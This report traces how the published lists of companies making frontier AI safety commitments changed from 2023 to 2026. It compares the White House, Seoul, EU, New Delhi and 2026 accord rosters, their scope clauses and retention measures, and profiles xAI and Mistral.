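# How the lists of companies making frontier AI safety commitments have changed since 2023

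## What the lists are and what it means to join or leave one

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that build the most capable AI systems. The companies agree to test those systems for serious dangers, protect them from theft and tell the public something about how they manage the risks. Governments began collecting such promises in July 2023, when the White House announced that seven American companies had agreed to a common set. Since then, the British and South Korean governments, the European Commission, the Indian government and a second US administration have published lists of companies that made other sets of promises.

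Some companies appear on every list, while others appear on only one. These differences could come from changes in the industry, or from changes in which companies governments asked and what they asked for. A few terms help distinguish these explanations. A *roster* is a published list of the companies that have made a given set of commitments. A *signatory* is any company on a roster, whether or not it formally signed a document.

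### Where the frontier lies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write prose, produce computer code and answer questions on many subjects, whereas an older kind of system might only sort X-rays. The frontier moves quickly. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, describing Llama 3 as the company's "latest state-of-the-art open source model" when Meta joined the Seoul list in May 2024. A model of that strength is far behind the frontier at the end of 2026, so a company can cease to be a frontier developer just by not improving its models.

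Each list has a scope clause that defines which models its commitments cover, and these clauses differ. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, hosts the Seoul text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and the commitments apply only to those. Taken literally, this means that a signatory whose best model is a year behind the leaders has made no commitment about any of its current models, though it remains on the list.

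The EU's code of practice is open to a wider range of companies. Any provider of a general-purpose model may sign it, and so may a "potential future provider", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, is meant for the few companies with the most advanced models. So a company's signature is weak evidence that it works at the frontier, or that it has a model at all.

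### Promises before laws, and instead of them

In July 2023 Congress had not yet passed a law regulating AI, and voluntary commitments did not need its approval. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported that the administration meant the commitments as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for legislation. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order.

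The EU, by contrast, already had a law, the AI Act, and offered the code as one way for companies to show that they comply with it. In the US, President Trump, who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, told AI companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the resulting Washington accord of September 2026 as self-regulation made formal. The accord's text does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

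Outside the EU, signatories take on very few obligations that anyone can enforce. O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some of the 2023 commitments called for third-party oversight without settling who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. The Seoul pledges carry no legal weight, as Rama (2024) observed, and Fortune (2026) describes the New Delhi commitments as voluntary. The 2026 accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements.

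James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, was sceptical on the first day, remarking that many technology companies had not lived up to voluntary pledges in the past. The argument for the pledges is that outsiders can check companies against them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

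The Seoul commitments do include one promise that anyone can verify. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025. The framework would explain which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced models, tracks the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 the tracker still showed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The official Seoul page records no removals, so companies that missed the deadline stayed on the list.

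Signing the EU code has more practical effect. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow it. A company that stays out or leaves still has the same legal duties, but it must prove compliance by other means and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

### The rosters

| Roster | Convenor | Date | Number of names |
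|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, first round | US government (Biden) | 21 July 2023 | 7 |
| White House commitments, second round | US government (Biden) | 12 September 2023 | 8 more, 15 in all |
| White House commitments, third round | US government (Biden) | 26 July 2024 | 1 more, 16 in all |
| Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 21 May 2024 | 16 |
| Seoul commitments, extended | UK and South Korean governments | 7 February 2025 | 4 more, 20 in all |
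| EU code of practice | European Commission | from August 2025 | 28 in April 2026, 21 in September 2026; on both dates also xAI, for one chapter |
| New Delhi commitments | Indian government | 19 February 2026 | at least 11 |
| White House accord | US government (Trump) | 29 September 2026 | 6 |

Some of these counts are better supported than others. The counts for the three White House rounds come from the administration's own announcements. The first announcement is preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the third, which added only Apple, is the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). In February 2025, the British government logged an addition of "organisations" to the Seoul list, but the log doesn't give a number. The figure of four comes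 from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The New Delhi list is the least definite. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments at the opening of a summit. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives eleven distinct names but introduces them with "including", so there may be others.

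### Four ways to drop out of view

A company can be missing from a list for several quite different reasons, so readers can infer less from its absence than it seems. A company can also effectively drop out while its name stays on the list.

*Withdrawal* is a company's own announcement that it no longer holds to a commitment. No withdrawal is known from the official White House, Seoul or EU pages, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, since a company could announce one on its own website without those pages changing.

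*Deletion* is the removal of a name from a roster by the body that keeps it, whoever wanted it removed. Lawise, for example, was on the EU roster in April 2026 but was gone by September, and the Commission's page gives no reason. Signatories may withdraw from the code at any time, and the Commission lists only those that agree to publication, so a deleted company may have withdrawn, asked not to be listed, or been removed by the Commission's own decision.

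*Omission* is the absence of an earlier signatory from a later, separate list. Amazon and Microsoft made the White House commitments in July 2023 but are not among the six companies on the accord of September 2026. Their absence from the accord does not withdraw their 2023 commitments, nor does it show that they refused to sign. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026), more AI chiefs met the president than signed, which suggests that access to the meeting did not determine who signed. It is unclear from the article whether those who did not sign had the chance.

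A company is *dormant* when it is still on a list but no longer trains models the commitments would cover. The standard example is Inflection AI, a start-up that gave up frontier training but that METR still counted among the Seoul signatories in December 2025. Dormancy is the hardest of the four to see because nothing on the list changes. Finding it requires comparing what the company builds with the scope clause.

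A company's absence from a list is better evidence of a decision not to join if the list was open to any company. The White House convened its first seven companies, so a company missing from that list may never have been invited. Any provider can sign the EU code by filling in a form and emailing it to the Commission. A large provider missing from the EU list more plausibly chose not to sign, although it may have signed and asked the Commission not to publish its name.

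### Fixed lists and current lists

The White House announcements of 2023 are fixed lists. Each records the companies that agreed on a particular day, and the archived page for the September round is now labeled "frozen in time". If Adobe or Palantir, two of the eight companies on that page, renounced its promises tomorrow, the page would stay the same and still be accurate, because it shows only which companies agreed on 12 September 2023. A company can be added only through a new document, as Apple was in 2024. Recording a departure would also take a new document, and neither the departing company nor an administration that has left office has much reason to write one.

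The EU roster is a current list. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission commits to updating the names "continuously" as it confirms signatures, and the list has lost names as well as gained them. The drawback is that each version replaces the last, so only saved copies show the changes. Someone who opened the page in September 2026 would have found 21 full signatories and no sign that there had been 28 in April.

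The Seoul list falls between the two. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the page that carries the list, has a public log with no removals and only two entries, one for first publication and one for the names that officials added in February 2025. The commitments include a request that companies publicly explain any change in their approach to meeting them, but no procedure for leaving. The original press release still lists sixteen names and omits the four added later.

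These differences make a simple count of exits misleading. It would make the EU code look far less stable than the White House commitments of 2023, because an exit can show up on the code's list of signatories but not on the White House list.

### Retention and overlap

Comparing separate rosters avoids part of this difficulty, because it needs only the names on each roster at a known date. One useful measure is the *retention rate*, the share of one roster's signatories that also appear on a later one. Another is the *overlap* of two rosters, which is the number of names on both divided by the number of distinct names across the two (the Jaccard index).

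Suppose an earlier list has three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and a later one has Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. Two of the original three reappear, so the retention rate is 2/3, or 67%. Four companies appear on at least one list and two of them appear on both, so the overlap is 2/4, or 50%.

If the later roster instead contains all four companies, retention rises to 3/3, or 100%, because all three original companies are still listed. Overlap is only 3/4, or 75%, because Dogwood is new. Since retention leaves out newcomers and overlap includes them, a growing list can have perfect retention but lower overlap. Retention also depends on direction, and would be 75% if measured backwards from the four-name roster to the three-name one.

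If the later roster contains Birch alone, both figures fall to 1/3. They would be the same whether Alder and Cedar went bankrupt, refused to sign or were never contacted by the government concerned. The length of the later list matters as much as the conduct of the companies. A roster of six names can include at most six of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments, so the retention rate between those two rosters cannot exceed 37.5%.

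Successive rounds of one set of commitments should be counted as a single roster, which for the three White House rounds contains sixteen companies. The White House announcement of September 2023 names eight companies, none of which were on the July list. Counting it as a separate roster would give a retention rate of zero out of seven, although no company had left. The EU code's September 2026 roster has 21 names without xAI, which accepted one of the three chapters, and 22 with it, so a comparison has to state which figure it uses.

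## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced the first set of commitments at the White House with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed alone, and the White House announced it on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The list has had sixteen companies since then.

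The eight commitments barely changed between the first two rounds, but the White House rewrote the scope clause. The new wording changed what a signatory has to do and also suited companies that were far from the frontier.

### The eight commitments

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), sorts the commitments under safety, security and trust. In summary, the companies promise to:

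1. have staff and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, a practice called red-teaming, with attention to weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias;
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies, and set up or join a forum for doing so;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are what a thief would need to copy it) against hackers and disloyal staff;
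4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for instance through bounties;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for users to tell that AI made a recording or an image;
6. publish reports on what their new models can do, where they fail and which uses are appropriate;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about AI.

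Many of the commitments are loose. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* that the red-teaming commitment sets no common tests and that the reporting commitment doesn't specify how often or in how much detail companies must report. The security commitment covers only unreleased model weights, so it doesn't stop Meta from publishing a model for anyone to download. Three days after the announcement, Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank CNAS (2023), argued that developers should probably face limits on how widely they can distribute a model that could threaten national security.

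### Comparing the scope clauses

The July and September clauses both limit any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models that are "overall more powerful than" a benchmark. They differ only in the benchmark, which is the "current industry frontier" in the July text and, in the White House's September *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

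The July clause gives OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of the frontier, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for image generation. It names no models from Meta, Microsoft or Inflection, which also signed. The September clause gives no examples, and a shared list would hardly work, because the clause sets the frontier for each company by that company's own models.

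Neither clause covers a model that was already on the market when its maker signed. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, interprets the July commitments as applying only to the next generation of models. OpenAI's commitments about particular models therefore did not cover GPT-4, then one of the best-known models.

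Both clauses also use the word "current", and neither text makes clear whether that means current at signing or at each new release. If it means at signing, the threshold stays where it was in 2023, and a July signatory would have to red-team any new model better than GPT-4, which by now includes models far behind the leaders. If it means at each release, the threshold rises with the industry, and only a model that outperforms all existing ones is covered. The list of 2023 models fits a fixed threshold better, while the word "frontier" suggests a moving one.

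If the line moves, the clauses work out as follows.

| What the company releases | July clause | September clause |
|---|---|---|
| A model stronger than any other in existence | Covered | Covered |
| Its own best model so far, but weaker than a rival's released model | Not covered | Covered |
| A model stronger than any released one, but weaker than one it keeps in-house | Covered | Not covered |
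| A small model, weaker than one it has already released | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nothing new | Nothing to cover | Nothing to cover |

The difference in the second row matters most. Under the July clause, a company that falls behind its rivals has fewer obligations, because its new models no longer beat the best on the market. Under the September clause, it still has to test and report on each model that improves on its own best, even if that model is weak by industry standards. The third row depends on a small difference in wording, since the July clause compares a new model with "currently released" ones and the September clause compares it with whatever the company has "produced", which could include a model it never released.

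Researchers who have tried to apply the clauses have had to simplify them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues judged every signatory on its flagship model at the end of 2024, regardless of which round it joined in. They acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

### What is left for a company that trains nothing new

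Five of the eight commitments apply only if a company has a model or system in scope: red-teaming, protecting weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, watermarking and public reporting. Red-teaming and reporting also depend on new releases, so a company that stops training models will have no further duty to do either. This is true under both clauses, since a company that makes no new models cannot exceed its own record or anyone else's. If the threshold for scope rises as better models appear, the company's existing models will drop out of scope and the other three duties will end too. If the threshold stays at its 2023 level, the company may still have to protect weights and pay bounties for models it trained after signing.

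The other three commitments still apply because they don't mention particular models. The company should share information through a forum, support research on social risks, and back AI projects and education that benefit the public. Parts of two others also apply, namely a general promise to advance safety research and a promise to work with other companies on ways to identify AI-made content. A company can do most of this without owning a model. Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen signatories with joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up.

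A company that gave up frontier training, as Inflection later did, or switched to another developer's models could therefore stay on the list with very little left to do and without breaking a promise. Under the September clause, only models "produced by the company making the commitment" determine the threshold, so a company that has never produced a model has no threshold. The text doesn't cover what should happen if such a company then trains its first model.

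### From model developers to software, data and chips

The July signatories either built large general-purpose models or, in Microsoft's case, had a close partnership with a company that did. The September group was much more mixed. Cohere mainly developed text models for businesses, and Stability AI mainly developed image models. Adobe sold design software, Salesforce sold software for managing customers, and IBM sold computing services to large organisations. Palantir made data-analysis tools, many of them for governments. Scale AI prepared the data, and Nvidia designed the chips, that other companies used to train their models. Several of these last six companies also trained models, but none depended on selling them.

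The July clause would have made little sense for most of this group. Salesforce, for example, would have had no model-specific duties until it built a model better than GPT-4, which seemed unlikely. Under the September clause, those duties would apply to any new model better than its own current best. The White House made other changes in the same direction. It added a sentence recognising that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" according to their roles. It limited the dangers listed in the red-teaming commitment to those relevant to a model's capabilities and use, and made testing and information sharing subject to privacy law and contractual obligations. The White House did not explain this last qualification, but it would matter to companies that handle their clients' data.

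Wang and colleagues think the adjustments did not go far enough. They found that some commitments made little sense for some signatories, such as stronger security for model weights at companies that largely do not develop models. Only eight of the sixteen companies made models that produce audio or images, so the watermarking commitment did not apply to the other eight. They recommend writing commitments for each company or for each role in the supply chain. The White House did this in a separate set of 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft have different duties because they run different platforms.

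Apple, a maker of phones and computers, joined the list in 2024. The announcement does not specify which of the two scope clauses Apple accepted.

### What officials said about the choice of companies

Officials never published criteria for inclusion on the list. In September 2023 the White House described the new signatories only as "leading AI companies" and "industry leaders". By July 2024 it was calling the first fifteen signatories "leading U.S. AI companies", although Cohere is based in Toronto and Stability AI in London.

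In May 2023 the administration met the chief executives of four companies it considered "at the forefront of AI innovation": Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four and three other companies signed the commitments announced in July. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) reports that BSA, a trade group for software companies, said that day that enterprise software companies looked forward to working with the administration and Congress on legislation. Less than two months later Adobe, IBM and Salesforce had joined the list. The group therefore grew from a few companies that the government already regarded as leaders, but there is no public record of which other companies the administration approached or which ones declined.

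Officials explained the later rounds in terms of policy and said little about the companies. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said of the September round that the administration was "partnering with the private sector and pulling every lever we have" (Cyprus Mail, *Adobe, others join voluntary US scheme to manage AI risk*, 2023). Palantir's Akash Jain called AI governance essential for open competition and American leadership (FedScoop, *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*).

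Apple's signature is the only one that an official tied to something the company had done. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser for AI, described it as "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products that Apple had launched the month before. By that standard, selling AI to a large number of people was reason enough to be listed. The growth from seven companies to sixteen therefore mostly shows that the administration broadened its view of whose commitments were worth having, and is poor evidence that nine more companies had reached the frontier.

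### No end date and no way out

Both texts state in identical words that the companies "intend" to keep to the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" are in force. The July text calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Zients said at the time that the White House would press Congress for the authority to hold companies to account and to "hardwire these actions so they're enduring".

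Congress did not pass the regulation anticipated in the 2023 texts. In July 2024 Buchanan told Tech Brew that the administration could not do some things by executive authority, and that he was unsure how much legislation would pass in an election year. Two years later the federal government was still asking for cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called on AI companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing for 30 days before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

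California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU's AI Act have made the question harder. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The framework covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights, both of which are also subjects of the 2023 commitments. The company is separately preparing to comply with laws on watermarking. Laws are therefore gradually covering individual commitments, but the duration clause treats all eight together. It doesn't specify whether a state or foreign law counts, how much overlap is "substantially the same", or who decides. This lets a signatory argue that the condition has already been met or that it hasn't, depending on whether it wants to leave or stay.

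Neither text has a procedure for leaving. A company doesn't have to give notice or reasons, and no official is responsible for recording its departure. The word "intend" further weakens the duration clause, because a company can change its intentions. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their promises, so a signatory could stop observing the commitments altogether without appearing to have left.

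### After January 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments "were not undone". A president can cancel an earlier president's executive order, but the commitments were promises by companies and imposed no duties on the government. Nobody is known to have revoked them since, and the Trump administration drew up a separate accord in 2026 without amending the older list. Both 2023 texts are now on the archived website of the Biden White House.

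It is harder to establish whether the companies still consider themselves bound. Wang and colleagues list eight signatories that had published material about their conduct under the commitments, including all seven from the July round and Salesforce from the September round. The other seven September companies and Apple are not listed. Nearly all of the material dates from 2023 or 2024, so it is weak evidence of what the companies thought after the administration changed.

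The best-documented case is Anthropic, which keeps a public page about its voluntary commitments. In November 2024 the page listed the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of promises. In March 2025 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that the White House commitments were no longer on the page. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) noted that the separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse were still there. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the removal was not a change in substance and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote.

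By 28 August 2025 Anthropic had fixed the page, putting the commitments back in the same fourth place. This supports Clark's account, although it doesn't explain why they disappeared, and the company might have been slower to restore them if nobody had noticed. Anthropic never renounced the commitments and its name stayed on the White House's own list, so this was neither a withdrawal nor a deletion. Someone who relied on the company's page would have counted Anthropic as a signatory in November 2024, as a possible departure in March 2025 and as a signatory again in August.

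Anthropic updated the page again on 23 July 2026. Most parts of the page end with a note listing related commitments. These notes include the G7, Seoul and New Delhi commitments but not the White House commitments of 2023. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic changed its mind about the White House commitments, since the notes in the November 2024 and August 2025 versions also left them out.

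## The Seoul list and the arrival of xAI and Mistral

On 21 May 2024, at the start of an AI safety summit they co-hosted, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI (Elon Musk's American start-up) and six organisations from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025 British officials added four more organisations to the list.

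| Earlier record | On the Seoul list from 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| White House list, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | none |
| White House list, September 2023 | Cohere, IBM | Nvidia |
| British summit statement of November 2023 only | Mistral AI, xAI | none |
| None of these | G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI |

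All seven companies from the first White House round signed at Seoul, but only two of the eight from the second round did. Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI did not sign at Seoul, and only Nvidia joined later. Apple signed the White House commitments two months after the Seoul summit but was not among the 2025 additions.

### What the signatories promised

Each signatory promised a safety framework by the next summit in the series, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Under the UK government's text, a company should first assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It should then set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. One threshold might be a model's ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company has to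 explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them.

The framework also describes the company's safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights from theft, and what the company will do if a model still reaches a threshold. If safeguards cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". None of the eight White House commitments required a company to stop developing or deploying a model.

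The weakness of this promise is that each company sets its own thresholds. Companies should seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but none of these actors has a veto. A company could therefore set its thresholds so high that it never has to halt anything. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed to another limit, on transparency. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share more detail with trusted actors.

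A few companies already had safety frameworks. In the UK government's press release, Anna Makanju of OpenAI mentioned the Preparedness Framework that her company had adopted the year before, and Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. At Seoul, companies that had never written such a document promised to produce one within nine months.

The Seoul signatories also affirm a set of "current best practices" that match the eight White House commitments one for one, from red-teaming and protecting unreleased weights to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. So xAI and Mistral made a version of the White House promises in May 2024, although neither has ever been on the White House list.

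The Seoul commitments differ in scope, however. They cover a model that only equals the best on the market, whereas the White House text of July 2023 covered only more powerful models. For companies further behind, the change from the September 2023 text matters more. That text set IBM's threshold at IBM's own best model, but the Seoul text requires IBM to test a new model only if it is as good as the industry's leaders.

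### Why the list looked different

All the companies on the first White House list were American. Of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, nine were American, two were South Korean, two were from Abu Dhabi, and one each came from Canada, France and China.

British officials wanted this geographic spread. A spokesperson for the technology department told Computer Weekly that the commitments set a precedent for global standards by "including companies from across the world". The press release named Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, before giving the full list. Neither government published criteria for inclusion or explained how it had approached companies, so it is unclear whether a company could have joined by asking. South Korea's role as co-host probably helps explain why Naver and Samsung were included, but no official has said so.

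A worldwide list also needed a text that companies could sign regardless of which government they answered to. The White House commitments were promises to one administration. The Seoul text refers instead to "home governments", defined as the government of the country where an organisation is headquartered. Zhipu could therefore sign the same text as OpenAI but consult the Chinese government, rather than the US government, about its thresholds.

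The focus on frontier models probably explains why Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI are missing from the list. A document about when to halt a dangerous general-purpose model had little to do with their main work. But IBM and Samsung signed, and neither had a general-purpose model nearly as strong as GPT-4, so the governments cannot have used the scope clause as a strict test for admission.

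### The four names of February 2025

The British government added Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia without announcing it. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed the change to the official document on 7 February and asked the technology ministry for comment, but got no reply. According to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended events there, the organisers quietly updated the list just before the summit. The official log does not record who approached whom.

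The additions raised the number of Chinese companies from one to three. All three had recently made similar promises at home. *AI Safety in China #19*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that seventeen Chinese firms endorsed safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, on 24 December 2024. The firms agreed to fund safety teams, red-team their models and allow more outside oversight. A government-linked think tank asked them to report by 15 March on how they were doing this. Concordia AI judged that the Seoul text put more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks than the Chinese commitments did.

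In January 2025, when Zhipu was still the only Chinese company on the Seoul list, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the similarity between the Seoul and Chinese commitments could lead to more agreement at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list a few weeks later. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei had also endorsed the Chinese commitments but did not join. DeepSeek's absence was the most conspicuous, because its free chatbot had just caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price. There is no public record of whether Britain or South Korea invited it.

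The log mentions no new deadline for the four latecomers. On the original wording, they had three days to publish a safety framework.

The UK government's log showed no updates to the official page between 7 February 2025 and June 2026. By then 01.AI had changed its strategy and SpaceX had bought xAI, but the page still listed 01.AI and xAI under the same names.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

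xAI and Mistral had already been listed beside the larger developers six months before Seoul, at the first summit in the series, which Britain held at Bletchley Park. On 2 November 2023, Britain published a statement on safety testing as chair of the meeting. *Safety Testing* (2023) names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI as taking part. Google owns DeepMind, so the ten names represent nine companies, the seven from the first White House round plus xAI and Mistral.

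These companies promised much less at Bletchley than they did at Seoul. They and the governments present "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests. No company agreed to a particular test or deadline. Most of the concrete plans, such as building public testing capacity and sharing results between countries, were for the governments to carry out.

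Press accounts describe firmer commitments at Bletchley than the official statement does. Computer Weekly reported that four major developers had agreed to open their systems to Britain's new AI Safety Institute before release. Citing Politico, it added that three of them had not yet done so by late April 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that eight of the Seoul signatories had agreed at Bletchley to "deepen" access to future models. The official statement supports neither number, since it names nine companies and contains no explicit promise of access. The companies may have made separate agreements, but the statement is better evidence of which companies Britain brought into the talks than of what they agreed to do.

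All nine companies reappeared on the Seoul list, alongside Cohere, IBM and five organisations on neither earlier list. The Seoul press release says the new commitments build on Bletchley with an "expanded list of signatories". The British government seems to have started with its own group of nine and added to it, which would explain why it included so few companies from the second White House round.

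### xAI

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023, according to Silicon Republic. He announced it publicly on 12 July, nine days before the White House announced its first seven signatories. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) described xAI as Musk's alternative to ChatGPT, with a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe".

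At that point xAI had no model. The company said it trained its first prototype, Grok-0, only after announcing its own founding. Grok-0 had 33 billion parameters, and xAI said it came close to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on standard tests with half the training resources. xAI then spent two months improving the model's reasoning and coding to produce Grok-1, which it called its "frontier" model. It unveiled Grok-1, its first public model, in early November 2023, within days of the Bletchley statement and after Britain had invited the company to discuss the testing of advanced models.

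xAI might have been able to sign in July. The White House text defined the new models it covered by comparison with the industry's frontier, so it could have applied to a company that had not yet trained a model. But the administration had met the chief executives of leading developers in May, when xAI existed only as a state filing, and the nine days between xAI's launch and the signing left little time to negotiate. No public record shows whether officials asked xAI to sign.

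Timing explains the later rounds less well. When Apple signed in July 2024, xAI had a model on the market and had already agreed to the Seoul commitments, including the paragraph that repeats the White House promises, so it is very unlikely to have objected to their substance. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, had welcomed the Seoul commitments as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". The administration may not have approached the company.

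xAI's models became much stronger after Seoul. It launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, according to Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. In the same period it bought X, Musk's social network, and in January 2026 it raised $20 billion from investors. It also took on further safety commitments. It published a risk management framework, which the METR tracker lists, and accepted one of the three chapters of the EU code.

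On 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it would buy xAI. Musk hoped to use the deal to build data centres in space, according to Tamsut's *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). Asplund gives a price of $250 billion in shares. The $1.25 trillion in the headline of Gerut's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026) is the combined value of the two companies. SpaceX listed its shares in June. In July xAI became SpaceXAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

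The name was soon out of date as well. In October, Musk said that the company would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The Seoul text has no rule about signatories that change owner or name, so someone who compared lists by name alone could think that one company had left and another had joined.

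The company kept developing its own advanced models after the merger, so it was not a dormant signatory. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the new model 61 points on an index that combines nine tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 63. Grok 4.6 was not built entirely from scratch. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer round of extra training than Grok 4.5 had received, followed by training on sample answers and by trial and error.

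The same results show that the Seoul scope clause is awkward to apply. The earlier Grok 4.3 scored 23 points lower than Grok 4.6, which Artificial Analysis described as a return to the frontier. Read literally, the clause may have stopped covering xAI's newest models for a time and then started again. Even Grok 4.6 is borderline, because it matches one leading model and falls slightly short of another.

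### Mistral

Mistral AI is almost the same age as xAI. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. That September the company released its first model, Mistral 7B, and let anyone download the weights. A larger open model, Mixtral, followed in December.

In February 2024 Mistral released Mistral Large, a closed model that it sold partly through Microsoft's cloud service. The company ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. By the time of the Seoul summit, Mistral had a fair claim to be near the frontier, and Infosecurity Magazine was calling it the French "OpenAI killer". It has continued to train large models, including Mistral Large 3, which it released with open weights in December 2025.

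Mistral has been wary of rules that apply to models themselves. In late 2023, while the EU was finalizing its AI Act, Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying general-purpose models. The French government took a similar position. In July 2025, Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

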